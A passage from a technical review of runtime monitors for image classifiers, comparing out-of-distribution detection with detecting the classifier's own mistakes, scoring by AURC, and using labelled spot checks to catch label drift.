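Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real task is to reject the classifier's wrong answers. If f(x) is the classifier's label for image x and Ω(x) is the correct one, the ideal monitor accepts x when f(x) = Ω(x) and rejects it otherwise. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. The ideal monitor depends on the classifier, so retraining the classifier changes which images the monitor should reject. This definition also removes the need to decide whether an image is out-of-distribution, which has no objective answer for a photograph at twice its normal brightness, for example. Checking the classifier's answer requires only the correct label.

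Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting OOD images substitutes for detecting the classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which accepts every ID test image and rejects every foreign one. They paired each of three ID datasets with nine foreign sets: three with new classes, three with blur, brightness changes or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a network). Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 scenarios.

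For new classes, every rejection was correct, since the classifier cannot label these images correctly. But the detector accepted every ordinary image that the classifier got wrong, so the median share of mistakes caught was below 93%. For altered images and attacks, it caught a smaller share of mistakes and also rejected many images that the classifier got right.

Even the 93% is inflated by the share of foreign images in the test. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6% of ordinary images and all images of new classes. If the test has equal numbers of each, a detector that flags every new-class image and no ordinary ones catches 94% of the mistakes. If only 1% of images show new classes, as might happen on a production line, the same detector catches about 14%.

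The best detector can also depend on whether the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes or to catch foreign images. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box, which accepts images whose features fall within boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of mistakes by a clear margin, but it had no clear lead at catching foreign images.

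*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, uses the same definition and notes that even the training set often contains images the classifier gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those images out while fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of mistakes it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were right stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no effort, and a builder could also make it before fitting an isolation forest.

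### Counting the failures that get through

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, propose scoring detectors by the silent failures they prevent, meaning wrong labels that pass without a warning. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average of the error rates among the most trusted image, the two most trusted, the three most trusted and so on.

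Suppose a detector ranks five images from least to most suspect, and the classifier's answers in that order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates over the first one, two, three, four and five images are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is 0.20. If the detector had put both wrong answers last, the AURC would be 0.13. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, which matters when a detection method changes the classifier. In earlier tests of finding mistakes, ConfidNet, a network trained to predict whether a label is right, beat a softmax score averaged over several randomised runs. But the training behind the averaged score also made the classifier more accurate, and in Jaeger's comparison that score had the lower AURC on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

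No method in the study beat softmax confidence across all the tests. The table gives AURCs as percentages for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Mixed with CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Mixed with TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
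| Mixed with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance score led only on some of the tests with new classes, and Jaeger and colleagues excluded the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images from those tests. They also found that rounding may cause other studies to underrate softmax confidence. A vision transformer's top probability is often so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit numbers, which creates ties. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for finding mistakes from 0.86 to 0.95.

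Some newer work follows their advice. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tests failure prediction on corrupted and otherwise shifted ImageNet images, and its main measure is an AURC corrected for the classifier's accuracy.

Softmax confidence also identified mistakes better than feature distance in a November 2026 test on ordinary images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tried to find its 708 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, and the distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class had 0.82. Combining the distance with two confidence scores gave 0.88, below confidence alone. The 5,000 most trusted images included 8 mistakes when ranked by confidence and 48 when ranked by distance. The experiment used one training run, a simple distance that ignores correlations between features, and no shifted images,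 so it provides little evidence about drift.

### Do rejected images carry more mistakes?

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) studied networks that recognise vehicles and other targets in radar images. They trained ResNets on simulated images with heavy noise added, then fitted a nearest-neighbour detector to the 256 features of the last hidden layer. They chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range over four networks.

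| Test images | Flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on unflagged images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 69–83% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 92–98% | 83–100% |
| Real | 16–32% | 52–78% | 76–92% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 25–80% | 36–100% |

On the noise-free simulated images, the flags were nearly useless for finding mistakes. The networks had never trained on clean images, so the detector flagged many of them, but the classifier found them easy. Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can't stand in for a measure of the classifier's performance. Their results on real images are more encouraging, because all four networks made more mistakes on the flagged images. The most accurate network's detector flagged 56% of its mistakes and 29% of its correct answers. (The last row is hard to interpret, since each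 detector left at most 21 images unflagged.)

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the results vary so much. The study used a network trained to locate runways in simulated views from a landing aircraft. Its OOD monitor, which closely resembles the pixel histogram, measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects any image with an extreme value. An image counts as a mistake if the network misses the runway or marks one in the wrong place. The rates below are the study's published shares divided by the numbers of mistaken and correct images.

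| Test images | Images with mistakes | Mistaken images rejected | Correct images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 27% | 19% | 20% |
| Mild brightening | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| Medium defocus | 42% | 100% | 100% |

Under any one condition, the monitor rejects misclassified and correctly classified images at almost the same rate. It detects the condition but barely predicts which images the network will get wrong. It can still help when conditions vary. In a stream where half the images are unaltered and half are out of focus, it would reject 74% of the misclassified images and 53% of the correctly classified ones, because the out-of-focus half contains more mistakes. The joint embedding had similar rates on the bottle line (77% and 51%), where lighting and defects also varied.

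Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor based on the network's features. On unaltered images it did better, rejecting 20% of the mistaken images and only 8% of the correct ones. But under the strongest noise it rejected 6% of the mistaken images and 46% of the correct ones, which is worse than choosing at random. They recommend running the image-based monitor first, then the feature-based one on the images the first accepts.

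In the driving benchmark, models made more mistakes on rejected images. Keser and colleagues used scenes from India to test networks that had been trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene. They ranked the scenes by similarity to Cityscapes, using Grounding DINO features and a normalizing flow. For the ResNet-50 network, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, was 43.6% on all the scenes. It rose to 44.7% on the three quarters most similar to Cityscapes, 46.9% on the most similar half and 49.4% on the most similar quarter.

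So the ranking contains some information about mistakes, even though the detector never uses the network it protects. But for most purposes, a gain of six points doesn't justify discarding three quarters of the images. At the usual threshold, the detector rejects practically all the Indian scenes, so the network would give answers for almost none of them. Keser and colleagues also didn't try ranking the scenes by the network's own confidence, which would show whether the separate encoder was worth adding.

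### When rejecting a right answer is reasonable

A classifier may label an out-of-distribution image correctly by chance. On the bottle line, the classifier's labels for bottles with the open mark were almost random. With two classes, it would guess about 50 of 100 such bottles correctly. A detector that rejected all 100 would do what the owner wants, but scoring it by whether the classifier was wrong would count about 50 of those rejections as errors. The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows, since a random guess among 100 classes is right only 1% of the time.

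*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which would discard a prediction when the network's internal features lack the content its output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. In principle, this would catch predictions that are correct only by luck. But the builder first has to find out which features the network relies on, which is much harder than comparing labels.

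Rejecting an image can also be right when the classifier is usually correct on similar images. Suppose a missed defect costs 50 times as much as having a person check an image. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 2%. If the classifier is right on 80% of overexposed bottles, an inspector should check all of them, even though four in five checks will change nothing. Simply counting false rejections would score those checks as detector errors, so the score has to account for the costs.

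The case for caution is stronger when no one can check the answer. An aircraft about to land can't wait for someone to label an image of the runway, and the builder has no measured error rate for untested conditions. Dario and colleagues accept many needless rejections on corrupted images because such images should be rare, but they admit that the monitors reject too many good images overall for use in safety-critical systems.

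Retraining on the classifier's own labels calls for similar caution, because including a mislabelled bottle reinforces the classifier's mistake, whereas leaving out a correctly labelled one loses only one example. However, the most unusual images are often the most useful for training, so a factory could have a person label them instead of throwing them away.

A monitor needs to be tested on both foreign images and the classifier's mistakes, as foreign images are not a good substitute for mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues, who favour scoring monitors on mistakes, advise including every kind of shift likely to occur, because a monitor that finds mistakes well in foggy images may miss them in images of new classes.

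### When the correct label changes

A detector that uses only images can't detect a change in the correct labels if the images stay the same, as with the tightened standard for printed logos. Pooling thousands of images doesn't help, because if P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of scores, even if P(Y|X) changes. A batch test will then raise alarms only at its usual false alarm rate. Softmax confidence can't detect the change either, because the classifier also computes it from the image.

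Suppose 400 of 10,000 daily prints are slightly pale, and the classifier correctly labels them sound. If the customer then tightens the standard to reject pale prints, all 400 labels become wrong.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, demonstrated this with survey data instead of images. Their classifier uses technology workers' answers to predict whether they have sought treatment for a mental health condition. In a simulation, they gradually weakened the link between saying that one's mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment, without changing the distribution of answers. The share of positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to below 70%. Two tests on single columns and one on the main components of all the columns gave no reliable warning. One raised occasional alarms, but these were unrelated to the size of the drift.

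Sometimes the correct label changes along with something visible, such as a redesigned logo. A detector may then flag images with the new design, but the flag doesn't show whether the old labels are still valid.

### What labelled spot checks add

A person has to label some images to find the mistakes that no detector can catch. The sample must include images that the detector accepted. If inspectors look only at flagged images, they learn how many flags were useful but nothing about the mistakes among accepted images. They should also judge each print by the current standard without seeing the classifier's label, which might influence them.

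Suppose an inspector labels 50 randomly chosen accepted prints a day, which takes about eight minutes at ten seconds each. If 6% of the classifier's labels are normally wrong, the inspector finds about 3 mistakes a day. The tightened standard raises the error rate to about 10%, or 5 mistakes a day, but 5 mistakes in a single day could easily be chance. Over five days, the expected total rises from 15 to 25, with a standard error of a little under 4, so the change would probably be noticeable within a week or two.

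Spot checks can also put an upper limit on the error rate. If 59 randomly chosen labels are all correct, the owner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the accepted labels are wrong. To say with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, the owner would need 299 randomly chosen labels, all correct.

Gogulapati used labelled images to choose how many of a classifier's predictions to accept, aiming for at most 5% wrong labels among them. With 250 labelled images, a rule based on the entropy of the softmax outputs could accept 71% of the test images. With 1,000, it could accept 85%, and about 2% of those labels were wrong. For the distance score, 250 or 500 labelled images were too few to guarantee the 5% target at any acceptance rate, and 1,000 allowed it to accept only 62%. The limits were strict because they had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once, so a factory that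 fixed a single rule in advance would need fewer labelled images.

Such a guarantee assumes that future images and their correct labels come from the same source as the labelled sample. It no longer holds when the lamp fades or the customer changes the standard, so the spot checks have to continue for as long as the classifier is in use.
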